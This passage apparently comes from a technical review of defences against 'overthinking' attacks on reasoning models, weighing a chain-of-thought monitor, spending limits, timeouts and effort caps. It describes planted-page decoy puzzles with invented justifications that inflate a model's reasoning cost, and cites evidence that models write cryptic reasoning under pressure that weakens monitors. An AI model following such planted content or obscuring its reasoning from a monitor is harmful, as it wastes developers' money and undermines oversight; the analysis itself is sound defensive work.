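*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an ordinary language model, with no extra training, to monitor the text of the target model's chain of thought. The monitor's prompt describes nine kinds of fault. It checks each step as it is written and sends a signal to stop the target model if it finds a fault.

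Of four monitoring models tested on 450 chains, the best located the faulty step in 392 (87.11%), more than 19 percentage points above the best rival trained to score reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues also report almost no false alarms on correct reasoning and negligible delay, and they say the monitor still works against attackers who adapt to it. If so, it has an advantage over RADAR and the early-stopping methods, whose developers didn't test them against such attackers.

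However, the 87% isn't a detection rate for overthinking attacks. Only two of the nine faults mainly waste computation: circular reasoning and drifting away from the question. The other seven, such as calculation errors, mainly lead to wrong answers. The figure also doesn't measure how many tokens the monitor saves by stopping a chain.

A monitor of this kind could recognise a decoy puzzle as drift, which RADAR probably couldn't. But OverThink invents a reason why the puzzle matters to the answer, and that reason might also mislead a monitor that sees the altered page. Showing the monitor the user's question without the page would be safer.

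Wang and colleagues define safe reasoning partly as a chain of thought whose length suits the complexity of the question. This definition leaves the original difficulty unsolved, because someone still has to judge how complex the question is.

Running the monitor also costs money, which a measurement of delay doesn't capture. If it rereads the whole chain at every step, it reads about 505,000 tokens for a chain of 10,000 tokens in 100 steps, although caching would reduce the price. A developer can't use the monitor with a provider that hides the reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar monitor that uses a smaller model or simple rules, but they didn't test it. They also cite evidence that models can write more cryptic reasoning when a prompt pressures them, which would make any such monitor less reliable.

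### Limits on users, time and spending

Counting requests doesn't stop an overthinking attack, so Gu and colleagues place the defence in the model and the serving software, where an operator can limit the work done per request. Kumar and colleagues did not test any of the cost controls that OWASP recommends.

A per-user spending limit would restrain a subscriber who sends expensive prompts all day, but it does little against a planted document, which spreads the cost over many users. Each OverThink decoy costs about 6.65 cents on o1, so a limit of $1 per day would let one user trigger the decoy 15 times. If 10,000 users each triggered it once, the developer would pay $665 and no user would come close to the limit. A limit for the whole application would stop the loss, but it would also cut off every user, which could be what the attacker wanted.

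A timeout limits the work only if it cancels the generation. If the application only stops waiting, the model carries on and the developer still pays. In the earlier ChatGPT example, a one-minute timeout would have saved some computation but left the user with no answer, whereas the user still got a correct answer despite the attack. The application could instead end the reasoning at that point and request an immediate answer, as Guan and colleagues did at each cut. The accuracy losses they found when models didn't reason suggest that this would work far better for simple factual questions than for hard ones.

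The simulations described earlier come closest to testing output limits on a busy server. In them, lower limits reduced the harm to ordinary requests but did not eliminate it.

Kumar and colleagues also propose setting the effort level from the user's question alone, but again they don't test it. If a system chooses the effort level after reading everything, a planted document could lead it to choose a higher one, but a third party who controls only a web page can't change the user's question.

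A question often gives little indication of how much reasoning it needs. Questions in SQuAD and MuSR average 11.5 and 15.3 tokens, and both can be as plain as "Who is the murderer?", but the MuSR story behind that question makes o1 reason eight times as long as a typical SQuAD passage does. Predictive Scheduling, the per-question budget method that Guan and colleagues tested, also predicts the budget from the question, and it fell short of its ceiling even without an attacker. A low effort setting wouldn't be enough, so the developer would need to turn the estimate into a hard cap. None of this helps when the attacker is the user, because the question can't be trusted either.
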